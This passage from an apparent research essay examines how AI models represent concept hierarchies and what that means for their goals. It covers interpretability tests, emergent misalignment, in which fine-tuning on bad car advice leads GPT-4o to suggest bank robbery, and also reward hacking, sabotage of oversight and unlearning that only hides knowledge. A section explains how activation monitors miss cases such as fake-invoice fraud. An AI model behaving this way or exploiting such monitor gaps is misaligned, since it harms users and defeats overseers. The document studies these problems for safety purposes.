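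Retraining the SAE from different random starting values can also help. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that latents from a randomised GPT-2 can also have high description scores, but they don't reappear from one training run to the next. Even in trained models, often fewer than half of the latents reappear, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), and the stable ones tend to be frequent and clear in meaning. Rare, narrow concepts are therefore the least dependable part of a hierarchy. But a latent can reappear without the model using it. For example, an SAE trained on Bushnaq's drawing network might find "giraffe" every time, even if the network doesn't use that concept.

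Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026) randomised parts of the SAE but left the trained model, Gemma 2 2B, unchanged. In one version, the dictionary's directions started at random and could move only slightly, keeping a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting positions. Descriptions of its latents scored 0.88 for accuracy, against 0.90 for an ordinary SAE.

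The limit of 0.8 still leaves latents considerable room to move. A latent within this limit can have a cosine of 0.6 with any chosen direction perpendicular to its starting direction, far more than two random directions usually have. When the directions couldn't move at all, one kind of SAE explained only 58 per cent of the variation in the activations, compared with 85 per cent for the ordinary version.

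The completely fixed directions did match trained ones on another test. Korznikov and colleagues searched each dictionary for the single latent that best identified a concept, such as a profession or a news topic. At one sparsity setting, the fixed and ordinary dictionaries both reached 0.70 accuracy, where guessing would give 0.50. Among 73,728 latents, some will fit a concept by chance, and we should expect the same when searching a large dictionary for its best dog latent.

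*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard statistics found brain activity that seemed to track human emotions. The paper proposes comparing every finding with the same analysis of randomised networks. If $B$ is the number of randomised networks and $n$ is how many of them score at least as well as the trained one, then

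$$p = \frac{1+n}{B+1}$$

With 100 randomised networks, the smallest possible value is about 0.01.

The paper applies this to linear probes. Probes on every layer of the language model BERT predicted whether a film review was positive better than chance, but no layer was reliably better than the randomised networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers reliably beat the randomised networks. A third test used Pythia-160m to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The word embeddings alone accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation, and about 38 per cent could still be recovered after they passed through random layers. The trained layers did better than the random ones by the end of the network, but much of the location information was already in the embeddings. A probe that finds "animal" in a late layer could likewise be reading information that was already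 in the embedding of "beagle".

A test is too easy to pass if the comparison is weak. *PhysSAE* (2026), which studies networks that solve physics equations, also compares each network with networks trained on other equations. It rejects the common test of shuffling a concept's values, because shuffling destroys smoothness and every smooth concept then passes. Park and colleagues' comparison with shuffled words has a similar weakness. Shuffling removes all similarity between related words, so embeddings could pass merely because "dog" and "wolf" have similar vectors.

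### The texts researchers choose

Text may make untrained networks look unusually interpretable, because a rare concept often has its own rare word and a random network preserves the differences between words. Chess, by contrast, has no symbol for a knight fork, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on chess in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones.

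The choice of text also affects which levels an SAE can find. Suppose an SAE is trained on text in which the only animals are dogs. The animal direction $\mathbf{a}$ and the dog direction $\mathbf{d}$ then always occur together, and a single latent along $\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{d}$ reconstructs both. The labels "dog" and "animal" fit that latent equally well, and only text about other animals could show which is better. *activation space interpretability may be doomed* reports that the features SAEs find depend heavily on the SAEs' training data, whereas the features the model uses should be the same whatever data the SAE is trained on.

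testingthewaters suggests trying interpretability methods on harder material, including gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. An explanation should also predict the model's behaviour better than simply reading the prompt would. The post reports no experiments, but the idea suits category levels. A prompt could introduce an invented breed of dog and then mention it again. If a dog latent fires on the new name, it covers more than a list of familiar words.

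### Concepts missing from the human list

A model can also use a concept that people left off their list. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, propose a way to detect this. Their example is a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and finds places by their distances from the North and South Poles. On the surface, moving closer to one pole means moving away from the other. But going underground shortens both distances, measured at that depth. The traveller can't explain this without the concept of depth.

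They call two known concepts $r$ and $l$ frustrated by an unlisted direction $j$ if

$$\operatorname{sign}(Z_{rl}) \neq \operatorname{sign}(S_{rj}\,S_{lj})$$

$Z$ is the similarity between the two known concepts, and $S$ is the similarity of each to an unlisted direction $j$, which comes from an SAE. If both known concepts are similar to $j$, one would expect them to be similar to each other, and the pair is frustrated if they are opposed. The strength of the frustration is the largest size of $S_{rj}S_{lj}$ over the unlisted directions. The similarities give more weight to directions that affect a classifier's answer, especially when the classifier is unsure.

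This isn't strictly a contradiction, because directions at 0, 50 and 100 degrees meet the condition. The middle one has a cosine of 0.64 with each of the others, which have a cosine of −0.17 with each other. Frustration therefore shows that the known concepts are related in a way the list doesn't explain.

The rule would flag a missing parent in a taxonomy. In the toy world of eight kinds, nothing is both a dog and a cat, so the two categories have a correlation of −0.33. "Animal" has a correlation of 0.58 with each of them. If the human list contained only "dog" and "cat", the animal direction would frustrate the pair with a strength of 0.33, measured by plain correlations. But "pet" would also frustrate the pair, so the rule doesn't distinguish a missing higher level from a missing concept that cuts across the tree.

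Parisini and colleagues tested the measure with classifiers that first predict a list of human concepts and then base their answer on those alone. For detecting sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines, the list included positive and negative sentiment but not the intensity of the sentiment. For telling gulls from terns, it included white upper parts and a gull-like shape but not a solid wing pattern. In both tasks, adding the missing concept reduced the frustration between the other two.

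The evidence is weak, with a p-value of 0.0488 in each case. The researchers also chose concepts they already knew would produce the pattern, so the tests don't show that the method can discover an unknown one. In simulations, frustration reduced the accuracy of these classifiers but not of ordinary networks that could use any information. A human-made list of concepts can therefore omit something that matters for a task even if every concept on it is sound.

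### Editing the parent and the child

Researchers can test whether a model uses a concept at a particular level by editing the parent and the child separately and checking whether the answers change as predicted. Suppose a model represents a dog as $\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{d}$, a cat as $\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{c}$ and a trout as $\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{t}$, where all the directions are perpendicular and of length one. The model correctly answers "Does it eat?" and "Does it bark?" for all three. It answers "Does it bark?" by reading $\mathbf{d}$, and a score above ½ counts as yes.

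The model could answer the question about eating in several ways. It could read the parent direction, with a score of $\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{x}$. It could ignore that direction and check each child, with a score of $(\mathbf{d}+\mathbf{c}+\mathbf{t})\cdot\mathbf{x}$. Or it could have both circuits and answer yes if either score is high enough. All three give the same answers to ordinary questions and the same activations, so an SAE would find the same latents. Editing the dog's activation distinguishes them. Each table cell gives the answer about eating, then the answer about barking.

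| How the model answers "Does it eat?" | No edit | Remove $\mathbf{a}$ | Remove $\mathbf{d}$ | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the parent | yes, yes | no, yes | yes, no | no, no |
| From the children | yes, yes | yes, yes | no, no | no, no |
| From either | yes, yes | yes, yes | yes, no | no, no |

Neither edit is enough on its own. Removing $\mathbf{a}$ has no effect if the model reads the children instead or has both circuits, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use "animal". *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a smaller example of the same problem, in which two nodes each copy the input and the output is on if either node is on. Each node alone explains the network's behaviour perfectly, and neither explanation is simpler than the other. Setting the nodes separately shows that the network uses both.

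Removing the whole animal direction would affect a model with only attributes in the same way as one that reads the parent concept, because it would remove eating along with everything else animals share. Researchers would need to edit eating alone. If the model still answered that the dog breathes and moves, it would be using separate attributes for these questions, as in Bushnaq's drawing network.

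The test also needs directions that don't mix levels of the hierarchy. If feature absorption has produced a dog latent that points along $\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{d}$, switching it off removes both parts, and all three explanations predict "no" to both questions. In Chanin and colleagues' experiment, switching off a latent for the word "short" removed information about its first letter, which is an effect at the wrong level.

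Some experiments on language models come close to this design. Korznikov and colleagues used a benchmark called RAVEL, in which researchers copy selected latent values from one word to another. A successful edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. Ordinary SAEs scored about 0.72 to 0.74, and SAEs whose directions had to stay near their random starting positions did at least as well. Even fixed random directions scored about 0.6. So selective edits can work with latents that don't match the model's own features. The benchmark also tests two facts about a city, its country and its language, rather than two levels of a taxonomy. The equivalent test for levels would change a dog into a cat and check that the answers true of all animals stay the same.

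Sakata and colleagues' edits involved several levels, but changing a place's country often changed its region and continent too. This would be hard to explain if the model stored each level in a separate direction that researchers could edit without affecting the others.

Even when an edit changes the model's answers as predicted, the result isn't conclusive. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* shows that editing part of a model's activations can have the intended effect through a different mechanism from the one researchers expect. Researchers can reduce this risk by copying in values from real inputs, which keeps the edited activations closer to normal, and by checking that random edits of the same size don't have the same effect.

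Even a clear result would apply only to the questions tested. Bushnaq's language model uses the elephant direction to recall facts about elephants and furriness to reason about allergies, so it has no single level at which it represents animals. An auditor who found that a model uses "dog" to decide whether an animal barks would have to repeat the test to learn whether the model also uses "dog" to decide what is safe to feed the animal.

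## What mismatched levels mean for a model's goals

An auditor who knows which concepts a model uses still has to find out which of them its goals depend on. A model trained to protect dogs acts on whatever concept it has in place of "dog". If that concept covers the wrong cases, the model can pursue its goal flawlessly and still do something its developers never wanted. AI safety researchers call finding the right concept "ontology identification", where an ontology is the set of concepts a person or model uses to represent the world.

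### Diamonds made of the wrong atoms

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, illustrates the difficulty by imagining a machine with unlimited computing power whose only goal is to make as much diamond as possible. Diamond is a convenient example because it has a crisp definition, unlike most things people value. A carbon atom counts as diamond if it has covalent bonds to four other carbon atoms. But the programmers may not know what carbon atoms are ultimately made of, or how the machine's model of the world represents them.

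Suppose the model is an arbitrary computer program that predicts what a camera will show next. The programmers can check its predictions, but they have no rule for finding the part of the program that represents carbon. They could give the machine the goal of seeing pictures of diamonds, but it could achieve this by putting pictures in front of the camera.

Programmers could instead fix the machine's representation in advance. Suppose they know chemistry but not nuclear physics. They restrict the machine to hypotheses in which atoms are the basic objects and carbon is "type 6", and to measure diamond they have it count the type-6 objects bound to exactly four others. Real atoms consist of smaller particles, so no permitted hypothesis describes the real universe directly. The simplest one that fits the evidence is that a gigantic computer, built of indivisible atoms, simulates quantum physics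 and sends the results to the machine's camera. The machine would then try to make diamond in the imaginary world outside that computer, and it isn't obvious what it would do in the real one.

The sensible response to learning nuclear physics is to redefine carbon as any nucleus with six protons. Arbital calls this utility rebinding and reports no known formula for it. Even a good formula would leave some choices open. Carbon-14 also has six protons and forms the same bonds, but it has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon, and physics doesn't determine whether carbon-14 diamond should count as diamond. Arbital compares this to asking how much people should care about chimpanzees. If minds are made of parts, a chimpanzee has some of a person's parts and lacks others, and facts about brains don't determine where the category "person" should end.

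A realistic system would run into this problem long before it discovered new physics. It would represent the world at several levels, with wings for aerodynamics and atoms for chemistry, and adopting a more efficient representation of diamond could break its goal's link to diamond. Among the image networks that Cammarata trained, for example, a small one has a single car neuron, while a larger one has neurons for specific cars. If developers had tied a goal to the single car neuron, that goal would have no obvious counterpart in the larger network.

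### Translating a goal into a new model

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, tried to carry a goal over automatically. The agent has an old model of its surroundings and a new, more accurate one, each with a finite number of possible states. Its goal is a function $U$ that gives a value to every state of the old model. de Blanc looked for a map $\phi$ that turns each new state into a probability distribution over old ones, so that the value of a new state is the average value of the old states it corresponds to.

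A good map should let either model stand in for the other. Let $T_0^x$ and $T_1^x$ be tables of how the old and new models change state after action $x$, and let $A_0$ and $A_1$ be tables of what the agent's sensors show in each state. With a second map $\psi$ from old states to new ones, the aim is roughly

$$T_1^x \approx \psi\, T_0^x\, \phi, \qquad A_1 \approx A_0\,\phi$$

and the same in the other direction. In words, translating a new state into the old model, predicting the result of an action there and translating back should give nearly the same answer as the new model gives directly. A program searches for the two maps that make the total mismatch smallest.

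In de Blanc's example, an agent's goal is to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor that it models as four cells long. Its sensors show only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. The corridor turns out to have five cells. After ten runs from random starting points, the best map between the new and old models matched left end to left end and right end to right end. It matched the second new cell to the second old one and the fourth to the third, and split the middle cell almost equally between the second and third old cells. The right-hand end therefore keeps a value of 1 and every other cell gets 0, as one would hope.

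The third of the four old cells has no exact counterpart among the new ones. If the agent's goal had been to stand there, the same map would give the fourth new cell a value of 1 (fully covered by the old concept) and the middle cell about 0.5 (half covered), so the agent would head for the fourth. That is a reasonable answer, but someone who had wanted the agent two cells from the left end would have preferred the middle cell.

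The map can't reflect such reasons because it depends only on how states behave and what the sensors detect. The two kinds of carbon behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so the map would probably merge them. That would suit someone who wants hard stones but not someone who wants to avoid radioactivity. De Blanc presented the method as a first attempt, defined only for small models of this type and too slow for large ones.

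### Values that depend on unseen things

People's goals refer to concepts in their own models of the world, and many of these concern things they never observe. Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* illustrates the consequences with an AI system that tries to learn what a person wants by showing them pictures from two possible worlds and asking which is better. In one world, a genocide is taking place in an obscure country. The person doesn't notice it in the pictures and rates the worlds about equally, despite strongly preferring the world without it.

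A system trained on such rankings would learn what looks good to people instead of what they care about. *the pointers problem distilled* describes the result as a rule that suffering is acceptable as long as nobody sees it. More rankings don't help if they all come from the same kind of evidence. The system would need to find the part of its own model that corresponds to the person's concept of suffering, and there may be no such part.

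This also applies to ordinary categories. When developers label photographs as "dog" or "not dog", the labels could refer to either dogs or things that look like dogs to the person labelling them. A fox behind a hedge might belong only to the second category. A system can learn "looks like a dog", and if it is rewarded for matching the labels, that concept predicts them more accurately than "dog" does.

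### Too broad, too narrow and cutting across

A model's concept can include too much, too little, or both at once if it cuts across the human taxonomy. These errors affect a goal differently. Suppose an AI system runs a rescue service with 100 working hours available. The animals waiting for help are 20 stray mongrels, which take four hours each to rescue, 10 pet beagles, which take five, and 60 pet goldfish, which take one. The developers want the system to rescue as many dogs as possible, but it counts the animals that fit its own concept of a dog and starts with those that take the least time.

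| Concept the system uses | What it rescues | Its own count | Dogs rescued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog (as intended) | 20 mongrels and 4 beagles | 24 | 24 |
| Animal (too broad) | 60 goldfish and 10 mongrels | 70 | 10 |
| Beagle (too narrow) | 10 beagles, with 50 hours unused | 10 | 10 |
| Pet (cuts across) | 60 goldfish and 8 beagles | 68 | 8 |

When the concept is too broad, efficiency makes the result worse because the system picks the easiest cases that count, which are likely to be ones the developers would have excluded. A concept that is too narrow wastes effort and leaves out mongrels, but it doesn't divert work to goldfish. "Pet" leaves out some intended cases and also diverts work to unintended ones, and the system that uses it looks almost as successful by its own count as the one that uses "animal".

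The risks are reversed if the goal is a prohibition. If developers want a system to never harm dogs, a rule against harming animals will make it too cautious about goldfish but will cover every dog. A rule against harming beagles would allow it to harm a mongrel, and a rule against harming pets would allow it to harm a stray. Developers who can't specify the exact concept would do better to choose a broader one for prohibitions and a narrower one for things they want more of.

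If the developers had trained the system only on pet beagles, they would have had no warning, because a pet beagle is a beagle, a dog, a pet and an animal, and all four concepts would have given the same results in training. The outcome would then depend on how the system chooses among concepts that fit its examples equally well.

### How people choose a level from examples

In *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, Xu and Tenenbaum (2007) studied this choice in people learning new words. They showed adults and young children one or more pictures or objects with an invented name and asked which other things the name applied to. People who saw one Dalmatian tended to extend the name to other dogs, while those who saw three mostly kept it to Dalmatians, even though all three examples were also dogs.

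Xu and Tenenbaum explained this with what they called the size principle. If the word meant "dog" and the speaker had picked three dogs at random, it would be a strange coincidence for all three to be Dalmatians. For a possible meaning $h$ that covers $|h|$ things, including all $n$ examples seen, the probability of that meaning is

$$P(h \mid \text{examples}) \propto P(h)\left(\frac{1}{|h|}\right)^{n}$$

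where $P(h)$ is how plausible the meaning was beforehand. Their model of adults fitted best when it gave basic-level meanings a head start. To see the effect, suppose a learner knows of 10 Dalmatians, 50 dogs and 200 animals in all, and starts by giving "dog" a probability of 80 per cent and the other two meanings 10 per cent each.

| Dalmatians shown | Means "Dalmatian" (%) | Means "dog" (%) | Means "animal" (%) |
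|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 80 | 10 |
| 1 | 38 | 60 | 2 |
| 2 | 76 | 24 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 94 | 6 | 0.01 |

A learner who hears a new word applied to one Dalmatian prefers the basic-level meaning, "dog", but loses that preference after hearing it applied to three Dalmatians. The argument for the narrower meaning assumes that the speaker chose the examples from everything the word covers. If the speaker lived among Dalmatians and had no other dogs to point at, three examples would be no more informative than one.

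Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model, usually resembles the case of the speaker surrounded by Dalmatians. Developers normally train the model to produce the right answer to each prompt, not to predict which prompts they will choose. If they train on 6,000 answers about cars, a model that has learned to change its answers only on cars and one that has learned to change them on everything can predict those answers equally well. The loss therefore doesn't favour the narrow reading, however many examples there are. If the learner applied the size principle, 6,000 examples would shift the odds towards the narrow reading by a factor of about $10^{26}$, even if the broad category were only 1 per cent larger.

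### Bad car advice and bank robbery

Language models sometimes generalise far more broadly than such a learner would. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws and found that it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment.

In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) tested how general the effect is. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4o on each set and tested it on 44 prompts, counting an answer as misaligned only if it showed malice towards people or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Wrong answers in any of the areas made the model broadly misaligned, and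 correct answers did not. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a copy fine-tuned only on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

The same thing happened when Wang and colleagues trained a reasoning model by reinforcement learning, where the only feedback was a score that rewarded wrong answers. A score contains far less information than thousands of written examples, and they suggest that training drew on something the model already represented.

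To look for it, they trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o's middle layer and picked out the 1,000 latents whose activation rose most after fine-tuning. They added each latent's direction to the original model's activations and kept the 10 that caused the most misbehaviour. Adding the most effective one, which they labelled "toxic persona", could produce misaligned answers in the original model, and subtracting it suppressed such answers in the fine-tuned models. References to a "bad boy" persona or "AntiGPT" also appeared in the written reasoning of some of the reasoning models.

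The developers described the training data as "bad advice about cars", and the next level up would be "bad advice". The model's behaviour fits a kind of speaker, someone who would give bad advice about cars and also recommend robbing a bank, better than it fits either category. In this case, the concept that governed how the model generalised was much broader than the training data and belonged to a hierarchy of characters instead of subjects.

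How broadly misalignment spread also depended on the training data. When Wang and colleagues trained models on real coding tasks in which they could cheat, deception and sabotage of oversight increased, but broad misalignment didn't appear. Bad answers written by people caused broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. And 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misalignment caused by insecure code, which would be surprising if training on that code had replaced the model's goals altogether.

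### Why the broad solution is easier to learn

A model can learn to misbehave in only one area, but this takes an extra constraint during training. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026), Soligo, Turner and colleagues got a model to give bad medical advice and behave normally elsewhere by adding a penalty for changes on other subjects. The broad solution, in which the model misbehaves more generally, reached a lower loss for a change of the same size and held up better when they disturbed the weights. It also changed the model's predictions for ordinary text more. Earlier work by the same group had shown that this broad misbehavior is a robust effect. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), it appears across model families and sizes, even when developers train only a single rank-1 adapter, which is about the smallest adjustment to a weight matrix.

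A simple calculation shows how a narrow solution can cost more. Suppose every question produces an activation with two perpendicular parts, one of strength 2 that all questions share and one of strength 1 for the subject. Fine-tuning has to learn a vector $\mathbf{w}$ whose dot product with a medical question is 1, where 1 means a fully bad answer. The narrow solution reads only the medical part:

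$$\mathbf{w}_{\text{narrow}} = (0, 1), \qquad \lVert\mathbf{w}_{\text{narrow}}\rVert = 1$$

The shortest vector that works uses both parts:

$$\mathbf{w}_{\text{short}} = (0.4,\ 0.2), \qquad \lVert\mathbf{w}_{\text{short}}\rVert \approx 0.45$$

Gradient descent that starts from zero finds the shortest weight vector that fits the training data. A question about finance has the shared part but not the medical part, so its score is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, and the bad behaviour spreads at 80 per cent strength. Saxe and colleagues' network extended a new attribute from one kind of animal to another by the same rule. Real fine-tuning changes many layers at once, so the numbers are only illustrative.

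The calculation also implies that misbehaviour should fade as questions become less like the training data. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. For each of 822 real user prompts that a model could answer harmfully, they measured how far the original model's activations were from the average for the fine-tuning prompts. After fine-tuning, another model rated how evil the answers were. Across 12 combinations of model and data set, the rank correlation between distance and evil rating averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the models before fine-tuning. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that activations from before fine-tuning predicted how well aligned the answers to particular questions would be afterwards.

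The correlation probably makes the effect look tidier than it is. Li and colleagues averaged the ratings over groups of up to 20 prompts, reported the layer with the best result, and used a judge whose ratings correlated with a person's at only 0.6. For every training set except insecure code, the prompts closest to the data were also the most open-ended, which left more room for a malicious answer.

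They also objected to the idea that fine-tuning switches the model to an evil character. When they told a model to be evil in its system prompt, its answers showed no trend with distance. If fine-tuning had produced the same switch, its effects should not have faded with distance either. This weakens the simplest version of the persona explanation, in which the new character answers every question. Fine-tuning could still activate a persona direction more strongly on some prompts than on others, which would fit both results.

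Other researchers doubt how stable the phenomenon is. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* reports that scores change considerably when a different judge rates the same answers, and that the usual measure can confuse misalignment with a general loss of ability. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that most of the models' apparent quick recovery after a few good examples came from a difference in answer length. Once the researchers removed that difference, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. Estimates of how broadly a behaviour spreads may therefore depend on unintended differences in the data.

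### Monitors with gaps

If developers can't be sure which concept a model will learn, they can still try to detect harmful behaviour from its activations as it happens. But a detector based on an SAE latent that seems to mean "fraud" can miss some fraud because of feature absorption, in which a more specific latent activates in place of the general one on some inputs.

Suppose 60 of every 100 fraudulent messages are fake invoices, and a latent for invoices has absorbed the fraud direction on them, so the fraud latent doesn't fire. A monitor that relies on the fraud latent catches only 40 of the 100. If the developers had tested it on a collection in which only five in 100 were fake invoices, it would have caught 95. The misses are also systematic. This monitor misses every fake invoice, whereas one that missed 60 per cent of cases at random would miss ten fake invoices in a row only 0.6 per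 cent of the time.

The activations still contain the information. If $\mathbf{f}$ is the fraud direction and $\mathbf{v}$ a perpendicular invoice direction, both of length one, a fake invoice produces $\mathbf{f}+\mathbf{v}$. A classifier that reads along $\mathbf{f}$ gets a value of 1 for fake invoices and for other frauds. But the classifier has to be trained, and it can learn too narrow a category. If the only frauds among its training examples are fake invoices, the shortest vector that separates them from harmless messages is $(\mathbf{f}+\mathbf{v})/2$. This gives fake invoices a score of 1 and every other fraud ½, which is exactly on the decision boundary. Labelled examples remove the gaps that come from the dictionary, but the classifier's category is still only as broad as the examples support.

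In direct comparisons, trained classifiers have usually matched or outperformed SAE latents. *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* describes a project that looked for tasks on which SAEs should have an advantage, such as spotting when a data set contains a misleading pattern. An ordinary linear classifier found the patterns too. Much of the SAEs' apparent advantage in combining information from many words also disappeared when the researchers compared them with a stronger classifier. They concluded that there was little evidence yet that SAEs were useful in their current form.

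Selecting neurons works somewhat better, considering that it needs no training. In the second part of their work, Shone and Dunlap used a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons based on the passages that activated them, their automatically generated descriptions and their effects on the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searching for keywords or similar text, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding the neurons' output vectors to the model's activations changed its behaviour about as well as trained methods.

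The neurons may be more useful when there are no labels because nobody knows what to look for. Shone and Dunlap studied fine-tuned models that researchers had deliberately given hidden behaviours, including emergent misalignment. They compared each neuron with the same neuron in the original model, which helped an auditor find the behaviour. The comparison also showed that fine-tuning reuses functions neurons already had, which fits the idea that narrow training activates a concept the model learned earlier. Most of the "unlearning" methods they tested, which are meant to remove dangerous knowledge of cybersecurity, seemed to hide it instead. Testing only the models' answers would have suggested that they no longer had the concepts.

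Probes, which are classifiers trained on a model's activations, are already a practical tool. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal when a model reward hacks, meaning that it earns a high score without doing the task its developers intended, and describes probes that detect this behavior in real time. The developers' category therefore seems to have a usable counterpart in the model, at least for the kinds of cheating they had examples of.

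In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it was turning away from ambitious reverse engineering. By December 2026, Anthropic's team had made a similar change, after long aiming to break models down completely into interpretable parts. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring for misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. One reason was that Claude Mythos 5.2 could solve more problems than earlier models without writing out its reasoning, so reading that reasoning reveals less.

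Neither change settles whether a full list of a model's concepts is possible, but some newer tools don't require one. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model represented its situation as a test without mentioning that it did. Such a description can refer to a beagle, a dog and an animal in one sentence, so nobody has to choose a level or a dictionary size. But because the description has to use words, a concept that cuts across human categories would appear as a paraphrase, which a reader could easily mistake for the nearest familiar category. The training also rewards accurate reconstruction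 without directly rewarding faithful descriptions.

### Do models inherit human concepts?

Optimists reply that the diamond machine is a poor guide to present-day AI. Its programmers had to find "carbon" in a model trained only on camera images. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of human categories, and they use words such as "dog" and "suffering" much as people do. On this view, the model has already learned the human concepts, so developers only have to refer to them and don't need to build a map like de Blanc's.

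Emergent misalignment offers some support. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) used SAEs to find latents that grew stronger in four open models after harmful fine-tuning. These latents involved sarcasm, deception, manipulation and the personas people use to get around safety training. Activating single latents made aligned models misbehave in up to 62 per cent of cases. Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for the sources of these latents and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. The search could only have found human writing, but the common theme suggests that the models learned "villain" from the same sort of stories as people do.

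But that example also shows why inheriting the concept isn't enough. The developers trained the model on bad advice about cars. It already had human concepts for cars, advice and villains, and training strengthened "villain", which the developers hadn't asked for. Similarly, a model with perfect human versions of "beagle", "dog", "pet" and "animal" could still use "animal" to decide what to rescue. The optimists' reply addresses missing concepts, but the problem in the table of rescued dogs is which concept the model uses when it has them all.

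A stricter test of whether training spreads along human categories is to change the form of the training data while keeping its content the same. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer code, so that a function returned the same harmful recommendation. They also rewrote a data set of unpopular aesthetic preferences, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and turned insecure code into advice. For a person, a harmful recommendation is equally dangerous in either form. Changing the format reduced broad misalignment by 52.5 per cent on average.

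The directions that fine-tuning produced in the models' activations also varied with the format of the training data. In Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, the direction from bad medical advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.80 with the one from odd aesthetic tastes, but only 0.46 with the one from the same medical advice written as code. In an Olmo model, the direction from bad medical advice was almost perpendicular to the one from insecure code, with a cosine similarity of −0.04. When Li and colleagues removed the insecure-code direction from the Olmo model that had learned bad medical advice, the model became more misaligned.

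Soligo and colleagues had earlier found that different harmful data sets lead to nearly the same direction, with cosines mostly above 0.8, and took this as evidence for a general representation of misalignment. But the data sets with the most similar directions all consist of advice or chat. So the model's category in these experiments was at least partly "things said in conversation". That category groups dangerous medical advice with a taste for bad recorder music, and separates it from the same advice in a Python function. This grouping does not follow the human taxonomy of harms, even though every model in the experiment was trained on human text.

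This evidence comes from fine-tuning on small, artificial data sets, and a developer who trains on varied examples should get generalisation closer to the intended category. In the two-part calculation, adding finance questions with good answers to the training data would make the shared part useless for telling finance questions from the original ones, so the model would learn the narrow solution. But developers have to know which contrasts to include, and they would think of finance and law more readily than of code that contains medical advice.

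The reply may also weaken as developers train more with reinforcement learning, which rewards results and doesn't require the model to reproduce human text. A system that discovers a better way to divide up molecules or software faults has no existing human word for it. Arbital describes this situation, in which a system finds a more efficient representation of diamond before it discovers any new physics.

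Researchers could measure the problem directly by repeating Xu and Tenenbaum's experiment on models. They would train a model to warn about chocolate when answering questions about Dalmatians, then test it on questions about poodles, cats and goldfish. They would repeat the training with one example and with hundreds, with and without contrasting cases, and once with the same warnings written as comments in code. If a model trained in chat gave the warning for all dogs but omitted it when a programmer asked for a dog-feeding app, the model would have the concept "dog", but the rule would be tied to something other than that concept.
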